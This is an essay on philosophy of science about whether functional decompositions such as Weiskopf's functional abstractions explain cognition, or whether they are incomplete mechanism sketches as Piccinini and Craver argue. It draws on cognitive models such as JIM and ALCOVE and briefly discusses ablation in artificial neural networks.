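# Functional decomposition and localised mechanisms in the explanation of complex systems

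## Explaining what a system can do by taking it apart

Functional decomposition divides a complex system into components according to what each one does. It is a common method of explanation in engineering, biology and psychology. A researcher starts with a capacity of the system, such as a person's ability to recognise a face, and explains it in terms of simpler capacities that together produce it. The researcher can also divide the system into its working parts and describe where they are and how they interact. Philosophers of science use the term "mechanism" for the parts and activities that together produce a phenomenon.

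Dividing a system by function need not give the same parts as dividing it by mechanism, and philosophers disagree about what follows when the two differ. Daniel Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that psychologists often divide a system into functional units that don't correspond to the parts of its mechanism, and that their models can still explain the system. Weiskopf calls this kind of division functional abstraction. Gualtiero Piccinini, Carl Craver and Cameron Buckner reply that it is an incomplete description of a mechanism. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem, because they can inspect every part of a network but may not know which functional units to divide it into.

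A bicycle with rim brakes can be divided by function or by physical parts, and the two divisions do not match. Its functions are propulsion, steering, braking and supporting the rider. Its parts, meaning the pieces a mechanic would remove one at a time, include a frame, a handlebar, two wheels and a saddle. No single part does the braking. The rider squeezes a lever on the handlebar, a cable along the frame transmits the pull, and pads press on the metal rim of the wheel. The front wheel also carries weight and helps to steer, besides providing a surface for the pads to rub on. Which division is useful depends on the task, since explaining why the bicycle stops requires identifying the braking system, while replacing a bent wheel requires the mechanic's list of parts.

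Braking is still easy to locate on the bicycle, because each step happens at a definite place. A functional component that matched no set of parts, even a scattered one, would be a harder case. Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation can legitimately include such a component.

### Functional analysis and mechanisms

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) argued that the heart's pumping explains the behaviour of the system that contains the heart, not why the heart is there. Philosophers had previously used a part's function to explain its presence, saying that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. Cummins objected that an artificial pump can do the same job, so the job cannot explain the presence of a heart in particular.

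A general law is enough to explain some capacities. Archimedes' principle, for example, explains why some objects rise when released under water. The water pushes up on them with a force equal to the weight of the water they displace, which is more than they weigh. Functional analysis is for capacities that depend on organisation. It breaks a capacity into other capacities, of the system or its components, that amount to the original one when exercised in a "programmed" way. Cummins used "programmed" to mean only that one could write the organisation down as a program or flow chart.

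Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line. Each point on the line has a task, and the line can make the product because the workers and machines can do their tasks in a certain order. A circuit diagram is also a functional analysis. Each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain electrical capacity, and the lines between the symbols specify the program. An analysis need not mention components. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe in which no step takes special skill. The simpler capacities in this case, such as stirring and pouring, belong to the whole cook rather than to parts of the cook.

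Some analyses of this kind are true but explain almost nothing, such as Cummins's example of explaining the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts. An analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original, when they differ from it in type, and when their organisation accounts for more of the result. Solving logic problems with components that store ones and zeros takes a very elaborate program, so the program is most of the explanation. Cummins concluded that as the program explains more, the physical facts about the components become less specific to that system, and it becomes plausible that a person and a machine solve a problem in substantially the same way.

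*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) restores the physical facts to the explanation by defining mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between starting and finishing conditions. One of its examples is the chemical signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Organisation includes place and time, since the cells must lie close together for diffusion to work, and the steps have an order, a rate and a duration. If a researcher writes the mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow whose activity nobody can name is a gap in the explanation.

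A circuit diagram that would satisfy Cummins leaves out details that belong in a description of a mechanism, such as what the components are and how they are arranged in space. But descriptions of mechanisms leave things out too. Every activity has a lower-level mechanism behind it, and Machamer and colleagues accept that scientists stop at whatever level their field treats as unproblematic. Neurobiologists, for example, do not usually describe chemical bonds at the quantum level. So if something is wrong with functional analysis, it cannot be that it stops short of the lowest level.

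### Decomposition, localisation and near-decomposability

Scientists seldom know a system's mechanism at the start. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies life scientists use to find it. Decomposition distinguishes the functional and structural components of a system, and localisation assigns specific functions to specific structures. Someone who had never seen a bicycle might use decomposition to reason that stopping requires a source of friction and a way to control it, then use localisation to search for the parts that do each. If cutting the brake cable made the lever stop working, that would support assigning the control function to the lever and cable.

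Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition and localisation heuristics, rules of thumb that can fail. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, describes how biochemists who rely on them assume that knowing the parts in isolation will explain how the whole behaves over time. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that neuroscience already contains explanations in which one or both strategies fail.

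In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon worked out when the parts of a system can be studied separately with little error. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

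In a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles, let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is zero for cubicles with no common wall, large for neighbours in the same room, and small, below some limit ε, for neighbours on either side of a room wall. If the rates are put in a table with the cubicles listed room by room, the large ones all fall in square blocks along the diagonal. Simon calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable. In the short run, each of its subsystems (here, the rooms) behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

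Simon admits that hardly any of the systems one could write down divide neatly into subsystems. His case for expecting such systems in nature rests on a story about two watchmakers, who each build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. One builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. The other builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the first watchmaker would need about four thousand times as long per watch. He inferred that evolution would favour complex systems that form from stable smaller ones, because they have time to come into existence. The argument covers systems that grow by assembly, and gives less reason to expect neat subsystems in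 systems that arose in other ways.

Simon's subsystems are groups of strongly interacting parts, which need not be near each other. In most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly are also close together, but Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. Similarly, a bicycle's brake lever interacts strongly, through a cable, with pads half a metre away and hardly at all with the bell beside it. "Where the parts are" can therefore mean their position in space or their position in a web of interactions, and a functional component may match a group defined in one of these ways but not the other.

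### How-possibly models and mechanism sketches

A decomposition on paper is a model of the system, and it may be wrong or just lack detail. Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, grades models on two scales.

The scale from how-possibly to how-actually concerns whether a model's parts are the system's parts. A how-possibly model describes components that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and were organised in the stated way. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the components and activities that really produce the phenomenon. How-plausibly models lie in between and fit the known constraints more or less well.

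The other scale runs from a mechanism sketch to an ideally complete description. A sketch has gaps, which the modeller may mark with a black box or a question mark, or cover with a filler term such as "encode", "process" or "represent". Craver objects to filler terms only when people forget that they stand for processes yet to be identified. A schema, in the middle of the scale, leaves out detail that a researcher could supply. Craver does not recommend complete descriptions for everyday use, because including every relevant factor would make them too unwieldy to be useful.

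Craver tests the scales on a famous case. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the action potential, the brief swing in voltage by which a nerve cell sends a signal:

I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The total current across the cell's membrane, I, is the sum of the current that charges the membrane, a potassium current, a sodium current and a small leak. The quantities n, m and h change with voltage and time, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose their form to fit the measurements. From the equation they derived the shape, threshold and speed of the action potential, among other things. One can read m³h as the probability that three activating particles are in place in the membrane and no inactivating particle is blocking the way. Hodgkin and Huxley had a similar idea, but they wrote that the equations' success was no evidence for it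 and that equations of very different form would probably have worked as well. Later researchers found the protein channels that open and close to let the ions through. Craver concludes that the equation alone did not explain the action potential, and that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about membranes and ions was a partial explanation, or sketch.

Weiskopf reads the scales differently. Any one of several how-possibly models might turn out to be true, so a model must move towards "how-actually" by gaining evidence. The second scale measures accuracy, and Weiskopf complains that it mixes how fine-grained a model is with whether it has the right components. A coarse model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, may divide it into three parts and be entirely correct. A model with components that do not exist has a much worse fault. The complaint seems right, and it matters because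 calling a model "only a sketch" may mean that it needs more detail or that it is false. Craver, however, defines the first scale by what a model describes, and researchers use evidence to find out where a model falls on it.

The scales also expose a weakness in functional analysis as Cummins first presented it. Craver objects that Cummins sometimes wrote as if any sequence of steps from input to output would count as an explanation. By that standard, the logarithmic sticks would explain how humans multiply. Weiskopf answers that one can test a functional analysis without locating anything. If a psychologist explains a child's ability to do division in terms of the abilities to copy, multiply and add, there should be separate evidence that the child has those abilities and uses them in dividing.

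### What-if questions as a measure of explanation

Both sides need a way to distinguish an explanation from an accurate summary. A barometer reading predicts the weather but does not explain it. Such examples persuaded many philosophers that fitting an event under a reliable generalisation is not enough to explain it. James Woodward (1997) proposed that an explanation should also show how the outcome would have differed if the conditions had been different. The barometer reading fails this test because moving the needle would not change the weather.

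Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, turned this into a measure of depth. Suppose that the height of a plant, Y, depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it gets:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. If a gardener who changes the water by a small amount ΔX₁ finds the height changing by about a₁ΔX₁, the formula explains something. It does not explain much, because it fails for a plant that gets all its water on the last day of the season. A theory of the plant's physiology would keep working under more such changes, and so would be deeper. In the same way Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but only near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet as variables, and hold on Mars as well.

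This report uses "counterfactual power" for the range of what-if questions that a model can be used to answer correctly. The measure appeals to people on both sides because it is defined without reference to mechanisms. It is also useful in practice, because someone who knows what an outcome depends on often knows how to change it. Weiskopf points out that this is not always so, since astronomers can say what would alter a star's output without being able to alter it. Even the Hodgkin–Huxley equation has some counterfactual power, since it yields correct predictions for many changed conditions, though none for interference with the channels.

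Two models are easy to compare when one holds under every change that the other does and some more. Hitchcock and Woodward allow that comparison is harder when the ranges of changes merely overlap, and that depth can conflict with accuracy, as when a rough rule for one field of wheat predicts better there than the theory of plant growth. They also insist that the relevant kind of generality is covering the same system under other conditions, not applying to many different systems. This choice is contestable, and it counts against functional descriptions, whose great advantage is often that they fit many systems.

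### Multiple realisation

The best-known argument for descriptions of that kind comes from Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). Fodor supposes that Gresham's law is true. The law says roughly that bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins they value less and keep the others. It applies to monetary exchanges, which may involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. Fodor grants that each exchange is a physical event with a true physical description. But a physical description of all of them would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or", covering every possible form of money. Fodor thinks it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if that list matched any category that physicists use. The exchanges are alike in what people do with the money.

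Fodor thought that psychology might stand to neurology as economics stands to physics. The nervous system may reach the same psychological end by different neurological means, and a computer with no neurons might satisfy a psychological description. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where physically different mechanisms carry out the same function. Fodor said that whether psychological categories match neurological ones is an empirical question, and he did not claim to have proved that they don't. Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, disputes the anti-reductionist conclusion others have drawn from multiple realisation, that physics cannot explain the laws of higher-level sciences.

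The argument concerns variation between systems, so it supports less than it may seem to in the dispute about localisation. A general account of braking can ignore whether a bicycle has rim brakes, disc brakes or a brake in the rear hub, but on any one bicycle the brake has a location. Showing that a good functional component has no location in a particular brain or machine would take a separate argument.

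### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. The input might be the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand possible labels. The network consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". The result is the unit's activation on that input. For example, a unit with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of zero has an activation of 0.5 when its inputs are 3 and 1. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −0.5, and the rule makes the activation 0.

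Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, often over millions of rounds. Nobody assigns each unit a function, and training, unlike Simon's second watchmaker, does not put finished subassemblies together. Simon's argument from assembly therefore gives no direct reason to expect neat subsystems in the trained network.

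Early advocates of such networks as models of the mind compared units to neurons and weight changes to changes at synapses, a comparison that, as Craver notes, later turned out to be quite loose. Researchers can also study a trained network whether or not it resembles a brain. They can then read every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. They learn little from a unit's position in space, because in a plain layered network one can swap two units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing the output. A location in a network is a place in the pattern of connections, and where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, the wiring diagram does not divide a layer into separate parts.

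One common way to find out what a component does is ablation, which means removing or silencing it and seeing what changes. In a network, a researcher might set a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and compare the outputs before and after. A component may have a function even if removing it changes nothing. Cummins observed that a person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, although someone with a healthy right kidney could do without it. Similarly, a network may lose a working unit and show no change because another unit does the same job. A large effect doesn't necessarily reveal a function either. A bicycle without its front wheel can't steer, brake or carry its rider, but anyone who wants to know how it brakes still has to find the lever, the cable and the pads.

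## Dividing a system by what its parts do

Psychologists can rarely identify the parts of a mental capacity by looking at the nervous system, because its visible structure gives few clues to what its pieces do for the mind. To explain how people recognise a chair, for example, they usually divide that capacity into simpler ones first and look for matching structures later, though Weiskopf holds that the explanation does not depend on finding them.

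### Functional abstraction, reification and fictionalization

Weiskopf defines functional abstraction as dividing a system into components according to the job each one does, whether or not they match the way the real system is organised. The definition covers only the basis for dividing a system, so some of the components may still have locations. Weiskopf also accepts that what a system does depends on how it is built.

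Weiskopf uses an example from economics in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*. A central bank influences the money market partly by setting the rate at which commercial banks can borrow. An economist can explain this influence without asking where the money market is, and that question may have no answer.

Functional abstraction involves stronger claims than a functional analysis that names no components. Cummins gave an analysis of the latter kind for afterimages, the patches people see after looking at a bright light. If someone projects an afterimage onto a wall and walks towards the wall, the patch seems to shrink. Cummins explained this by the capacities to tell whether an object is in view, to register its distance and the size of its retinal image, and to calculate its apparent size from the two. The retinal image stays the same size while the distance falls, so the calculated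 size falls too. All these capacities belong to the whole person, and the flow chart connecting them shows only which depend logically on which. In the models that interest Weiskopf, by contrast, components pass information to one another, and an earlier stage in the model represents an earlier event in the person. Such a model can be wrong about causes even when it is right about which capacities people have.

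A functional abstraction also differs from a black box, which modellers expect someone to fill in later. Further work on a functional abstraction may only divide it into smaller functional components, none of which has to match a part of the mechanism.

Reification means treating something in a model as a stable object when the system contains no such object. Weiskopf's standard example is the symbol in computer-like theories of thought. In these theories, symbols can be copied, moved, stored and deleted, like words on a page. The brain seems to contain no such stable objects, because every neural event that might serve as a symbol is a process. Some theorists conclude that psychologists should give up models with symbols. Weiskopf calls this an overreaction, since treating a process as an object can be the most manageable way to describe what it does.

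Fictionalization goes further than reification, in which a component stands for something real that is less unified or less stable than the model implies. In fictionalization, the modeller knowingly includes a component that matches nothing in the system, because the model would not work without it. The system does perform the component's job, but not through anything like that component.

### Recognising objects: JIM

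John Hummel and Irving Biederman published JIM, short for "John and Irv's Model", in 1992 to explain how people recognise an object from many viewpoints. Biederman had proposed that people see objects as arrangements of "geons", simple solid shapes such as blocks, cylinders and cones. *Dynamic Binding*, an earlier account of this approach, describes how the network uses the edges in an image to identify the object's geons and the relations between them. Because geons are three-dimensional, the same description can fit the object from different angles.

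JIM has seven layers. Suppose its input is a drawing of a table lamp with a cone-shaped shade above a cylindrical base. Layer 1 works like a simplified retina and represents the edges of the drawing. Layer 2 contains three separate networks, which pick out the points where edges meet (vertices), the axes of symmetry, and rough filled areas called blobs. Layer 3 uses these to work out attributes such as whether a geon's axis is straight or curved, how large and elongated the geon is, and which way it points. One set of values defines the shade and another defines the base.

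Layers 4 and 5 use size, orientation and position to compute relations, such as the shade being above the base. Each cell in layer 6 represents one geon and its relations to the others, for example a cone above something else. Layer 7 sums the activity in layer 6 over time to identify an object.

The lamp activates two sets of attribute values, and the network has to keep them apart. Otherwise it might combine the shape of the shade with the position of the base. JIM solves this by timing, since cells that represent properties of the same geon fire together. To synchronise the cells, Hummel and Biederman connected them by "fast enabling links", which are separate from the connections that excite or inhibit cells. A signal crosses any number of these links instantly. They acknowledged that infinite speed was clearly incorrect, and added that it was more than the task required.

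Weiskopf classes the layers as functional abstractions. The model requires some stable pattern of activity to perform each layer's function, but not three separate maps in the brain for vertices, axes and blobs. He treats the calculation of symmetry axes as a black box. Hummel and Biederman had not worked out how to calculate the axes, so they entered them by hand. The geon cells could count as reifications if a changing pattern of activity spread over many neurons performs their function in the brain.

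Weiskopf uses the fast enabling links in Hummel and Biederman's model as his example of a fiction. Distant regions of the brain do sometimes synchronise their activity, but Weiskopf is certain that they do not do it through special high-speed fibres with no other function. Hummel and Biederman also defended the links at length and expected later versions of the model to need them, so they did not intend the links as placeholders for details to be filled in later.

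The infinite speed seems less important than Weiskopf's discussion suggests. If the task needs less than infinite speed, a version of JIM with very fast links should do as well, and the infinite speed is an exaggeration like the frictionless surfaces of elementary physics. The dedicated links, however, are fictional, and this limits the what-if questions that JIM can answer. Researchers can use the model to predict how disrupting synchrony affects recognition, and test the prediction on people. But cutting a single link in the model corresponds to nothing that could happen in a person, so a prediction about its effects can't be true of people.

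### Sorting by stored examples: ALCOVE

The other two models concern categorisation, the capacity to judge what sort of thing something is. Both descend from a model that Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. He represented each remembered example of a category as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size and colour. The closer a new item is to the remembered members of a category, the more likely people are to put it in that category.

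Kruschke's *ALCOVE* turned this idea into a network that learns. Each input node encodes one dimension, and an "attention strength" gates each node, so some dimensions count for more than others. The next layer has one node for each stored example, whose activation equals that example's similarity to the new item. These nodes connect to category nodes through weights that measure how strongly each example is associated with each category. The network then converts the category nodes' activations into a probability for each answer.

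For dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, the similarity of a new item s to a stored item h is

similarity = exp(−c × Σ αᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|)

Here |hᵢ − sᵢ| is the difference between the two items on dimension i, αᵢ is the attention to that dimension, and the sum runs over all dimensions. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity approaches 0 as the distance between items grows.

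Suppose that the first dimension is shape (0 for a circle, 1 for a square) and the second is colour (0 for white, 1 for black). The new item is a white square, (1,0). Memory holds a black square, A, at (1,1), and a white circle, B, at (0,0). The white square differs from A only in colour and from B only in shape. With c = 2, the similarities are:

| Attention to shape and colour | Distance to A | Similarity to A | Distance to B | Similarity to B |
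|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

A and B tie when attention is equal, but attention to shape favours A, although neither the new item nor the memories have changed. ALCOVE turns similarities into answers by giving each category a probability proportional to exp(φ × activation), where φ is a constant. If A and B belong to different categories, each has an association of 1 with its own category and 0 with the other, and φ = 5, attention to shape raises the chance of choosing A's category from 50% to about 96%.

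Kruschke pictures attention as stretching the space along one dimension and shrinking it along another. Training adjusts the attention strengths as well as the associations, so the network, ALCOVE, learns how much to stretch. If four items form the corners of a square, with the two on the left in one category and the two on the right in the other, attention shifts to the horizontal dimension. ALCOVE cannot stretch the space diagonally, which fits the fact that people tend to take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary.

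Kruschke's diagram has an attention gate on each input node, before the comparison with memory, whereas in the formula attention multiplies the difference between the new item and a stored one. Multiplying the new item and all the memories by the attention strengths in advance gives the same numbers. In the worked example, 0.9 × |0 − 1| equals |0.9 × 0 − 0.9 × 1|. A brain that rescaled perceptions and memories before comparing them would therefore make the same choices as one that weighted every difference during the comparison.

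The formula does exclude some arrangements. Suppose attention weakened the incoming item from (1,0) to (0.9,0) but left the memories unchanged. The distance to A would then be 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and the distance to B would be 0.9. The white square would have a similarity of 0.11 to A and 0.17 to B, which reverses the result in the table. People's choices can therefore count against some hypotheses about where attention acts, but they cannot establish where it acts.

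This supports Weiskopf's reading of the gates as functional abstractions. By attention's "place" in categorisation, he means only that it has a certain effect on the process, and no single spot in the brain need produce that effect. An attention strength may also be a reification, since one number in the model could stand for many separate adjustments, one for each memory. Cameron Buckner bases an objection on the point that a model would answer further questions if it specified which of the remaining arrangements holds.

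Whether ALCOVE contains a fiction is less clear. The best candidate is its rule for adjusting attention, which uses backpropagation, a procedure that passes error information backwards through a network. Phillips (2004) calls this biologically implausible and proposes a replacement based on how the brain's dopamine system learns from reward. Weiskopf's fictions are components that modellers do not clearly intend to replace. Phillips treats the rule as an obstacle to understanding the neural basis of category learning, so on this account it is closer to a stopgap than a fiction.

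### Sorting by clusters: SUSTAIN

ALCOVE stores every example separately. In *SUSTAIN*, Love, Medin and Gureckis describe a network that starts with a simple division into categories and adds complexity only when necessary. If it has seen only birds and ground-dwelling mammals, it might reasonably classify a bat as a bird. When it learns that the bat is a mammal, it adds a new cluster for it. That cluster can then help to explain later cases and may grow into a prototype, which summarises what a group of items has in common.

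SUSTAIN's input is a list of features with separate values, such as "has wings: yes", and the category label can be one of them. Attention adjusts the influence of each feature, as in ALCOVE. The network then compares the item with its clusters, most of which are averages of several examples. The clusters inhibit one another, so a strong match suppresses the rest. The winning cluster fills in whatever the input left out. If an item looks like a cat but the input omits its sound, the network can infer that it meows. It usually fills in the label "cat" the same way and passes it to a decision stage, which produces the answer.

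The stages of SUSTAIN are functional abstractions for the same reason as those of JIM. The attention gates are too, but the mathematics behind them differs between models, so two models can both have an "attention gate" that does different things. In SUSTAIN, the attention to a dimension sets how sharply similarity falls as an item and a cluster differ on it and how much that dimension counts in the overall average.

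A cluster is a natural candidate for reification because in the model it is a single thing that persists and moves as new examples arrive, while a person's knowledge of cats may have no such unity in the brain. Weiskopf thinks it most plausible that the brain stores examples across wide areas of cortex. He identifies no fiction in either categorisation model, so the case for fictions rests on JIM.

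### Activation in working memory

The clearest reification among his examples comes from research on reading. To understand "The dog that the cat scratched ran away", a reader has to keep the dog in mind while working out who scratched whom. In *A capacity theory of comprehension* (1992), Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed that holding information and processing it both draw on "activation", which here means a limited resource rather than the value of one unit in a network. A processing step takes place only if it gathers enough activation. When demand reaches the limit, items in use lose some of their activation, and the reader may forget the start of the sentence or take longer to understand it. Just and Carpenter used differences in people's total activation to account for differences in how well college-age adults understand language.

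The model treats activation as one quantity, but no single quantity in the brain corresponds to it. As Weiskopf reports, Just, Carpenter and a colleague later wrote that activation reflects how neurotransmitters work, the metabolic systems that support them, and the connections and physical condition of the network. Combining these factors lets researchers describe ordinary reading, individual differences and the effects of brain injury in the same terms. It also provides a causal explanation, in which a person with less activation available can process less at once.

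The simplification is safe only while the combined resources have similar effects on comprehension. Suppose a drug that weakened the chemical messengers made readers forget words, while damage to connections made them confuse who did what. A model with a single quantity could not represent the difference. Researchers would have to split activation into at least two resources, and they could discover this from readers' errors alone, without knowing where either resource was.

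### Testing a model that gives no locations

Weiskopf argues that a model can still fail even if its components need not match parts of the brain, because researchers can judge it by the same standards as a description of a mechanism. Researchers can ask how well the evidence supports the model, how accurate it is, whether it answers what-if questions, and whether it fits what they already know.

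Evidence for the models comes mostly from behaviour. Resizing an object, moving it across the image or mirror-reversing it makes little difference to how well people or JIM recognise it, but both do worse when the image is rotated in its own plane. The shared failure is more informative, because there is no reason to expect a program designed only to recognise objects to do worse under the same conditions as people.

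Kruschke tested ALCOVE against a classic 1961 experiment in which Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins measured how hard it is for people to learn different ways of sorting the same items. Rules that depended on fewer dimensions were easier to learn, and the experimenters concluded that people must be learning what to attend to. ALCOVE matches this order of difficulty. According to *Connectionist Modelling of Category Learning*, it can do so only because it includes selective attention. The attention gates therefore make an identifiable contribution to the model's success, although nobody has assigned them a location.

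ALCOVE also reproduces a mistake that people make. In several experiments, people learned to sort items into a common category and a rare one. An item with one particular feature alone was equally likely to belong to either category, yet people chose the rare one more than half the time. A simple model that counted how often each feature had appeared in each category did not predict this. Kruschke reports that ALCOVE fits the results at least as well as the network other researchers had proposed to explain them.

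A good fit is weaker evidence when the modeller can adjust the model to the data. ALCOVE has four adjustable constants, including c and φ. SUSTAIN does better because, as Weiskopf notes, it has succeeded on many different tasks with one set of values. The models also fail in ways that researchers can detect. *Connectionist Modelling of Category Learning* identifies a problem for networks based on stored examples when the number of dimensions varies between items. ALCOVE's formula sums over a fixed list of dimensions, and it is not obvious what to enter for a dimension that an item lacks.

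The second standard, accuracy, also applies to models that don't say where their parts are located. In ALCOVE people store only individual examples, while in SUSTAIN they also store summaries of them, and at most one of these models can be right about a given person on a given task. Models can also be more or less detailed. Weiskopf imagines two analyses of the capacity to rotate a mental image, one in steps of two degrees and the other in steps of five. Both are at the same general level, but they give different accounts of how the capacity works.

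Researchers can answer what-if questions by running the models on new items, changing their settings or deliberately damaging them. Kruschke trained ALCOVE on items that followed a simple rule, except for two that appeared four times as often as the others. The network learned the exceptions better at first because their associations grew faster. Later its attention shifted away from the irrelevant dimension, and it became more accurate on the items that followed the rule than on the exceptions. Kruschke called this a provocative demonstration and was still running the corresponding experiments on people. Without those results, the simulation showed only what ALCOVE would do. It could help explain human learning if people went through the same stages for the same reason.

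Weiskopf later gave a better example, in which experimenters intervene on people. It comes from Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model of working memory, one component of which is the "phonological loop". The loop holds a few sounds for a short time and refreshes them by silent rehearsal. It also converts written words into sounds. If people have such a loop, experimenters should be able to interfere with it in specific ways:

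- People find a list of similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, map, cab, can", harder to recall than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen". Similarity of meaning has no such effect.
- Recall drops sharply if people have to keep repeating an unrelated word while they remember a list.
- Speech in an unfamiliar language makes it harder to memorise written digits than silence or white noise does.

When the words are written, the repetition task also removes the difference in recall between similar-sounding and dissimilar lists. According to the model, this happens because the loop needs silent speech to turn written words into sounds, and repeating another word occupies silent speech. The vaguer hypothesis that doing two things at once makes memory worse would predict lower scores on both kinds of list, but it would not explain why the difference between them disappears.

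Weiskopf concludes that components like the loop can act as "control variables", a term from the philosopher John Campbell. Changing a control variable makes a large, specific and systematic difference to an outcome, much as turning a dial does. The experiments support that description, but they are weaker evidence that the loop is a component, because the experimenters changed the words and the tasks rather than acting directly on the loop. A defender of Cummins's kind of analysis could say that the whole person has a capacity to rehearse sounds and that the experiments interfere with that capacity. Weiskopf would reply that the order of events matters, since written words must become sounds before they enter the store. He also argues that such components can meet tests that Craver devised for the real parts of mechanisms.

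These results answer the charge that functional models are unconstrained. Psychologists can reject a model because it doesn't fit the errors people make, or because it conflicts with a better-supported model of a related capacity such as attention. They can also use evidence from the brain. Weiskopf allows any kind of evidence to count for or against a functional model, and denies only that the model has to include details about the brain to be explanatory.

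### Functional kinds

There are countless ways to group things by function, and most, such as "things that can be knocked over with a feather", are of no use to science. In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf proposes that a functional category is a genuine kind to the extent that it plays an important part in well-supported models of many capacities.

One of his examples is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a regular rhythm. Such circuits help explain how lampreys swim, how lobsters digest food and how people walk with a steady gait. These circuits can be built in very different ways. Researchers simulated a three-neuron circuit from the lobster with many combinations of connections, and more than 450,000 versions produced a rhythm close to the one they measured in lobsters. In another experiment, researchers replaced one neuron of the real circuit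 with an electronic one and could still get the circuit to produce its usual pattern.

Weiskopf's proposal is a reply to a dilemma that Lawrence Shapiro raised for multiple realisation. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew both remove corks. Shapiro argued that if they do it in different ways, they belong to different kinds, so they don't realise a single kind. If they do it in the same way, they are not two realisations. Weiskopf accepts that the mechanisms may belong to different kinds, but denies that this prevents them from sharing a higher-level kind.

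Weiskopf's main evidence is lateral inhibition, in which active cells in the eye dampen the signals of their neighbours and so sharpen the contrast at edges. In the horseshoe crab, a seemingly random tangle of fibres does this, using histamine as the chemical messenger. In mammals, cells in an orderly layer of the retina do it with a different messenger. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that do it without chemical messengers. Both crabs and mammals see illusory light and dark bands at the ends of a gradual change in brightness, and the standard explanation is lateral inhibition. Weiskopf notes that this explanation of the bands may be wrong, but crabs and mammals would still have lateral inhibition in common.

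On Weiskopf's view, short-term memory stores count as a kind because successful models of many capacities include them. Philosophers have usually required instead that many general truths hold of a kind's members. Few interesting truths may hold of every short-term memory store, since a brain might keep information in a repeating pattern of firing and a computer in electrical registers. For Weiskopf, being a kind is a matter of degree, which depends on how large a role a category plays in the models and how widely the models apply. He later connected the idea to control variables, describing functional kinds as robust, repeatable features of models that serve in many explanations.

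Pattern generators and lateral inhibition, like bicycle brakes, vary between systems but can have a clear location in each. The lobster's rhythm comes from a known cluster of nerve cells, and lateral inhibition takes place between neighbouring cells in the eye.

Attention gates are the more important test because their location is uncertain. Their presence in both ALCOVE and SUSTAIN is some evidence for them, but both models inherited them from Nosofsky's model. The two models therefore provide less independent support for attention gates than lobsters and lampreys provide for pattern generators. Fast enabling links have even less support, since JIM is the only one of these models that needs them.

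## The argument that functional analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms

Weiskopf accepts attention gates as components of an explanation even though nobody has found where they are. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver think an explanation with such components is unfinished. In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), they argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, which describe some of what a mechanism does and leave out the structures that do it. In his announcement of the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini writes that a functional analysis "turns into a full-blown mechanistic explanation" once someone fills in the missing structure.

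### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Psychological explanations are therefore mechanistic.

Most of Piccinini and Craver's opponents accept the first premise, which covers only explanations of capacities. It doesn't apply, for example, when a psychologist explains a person's aggressiveness by their upbringing.

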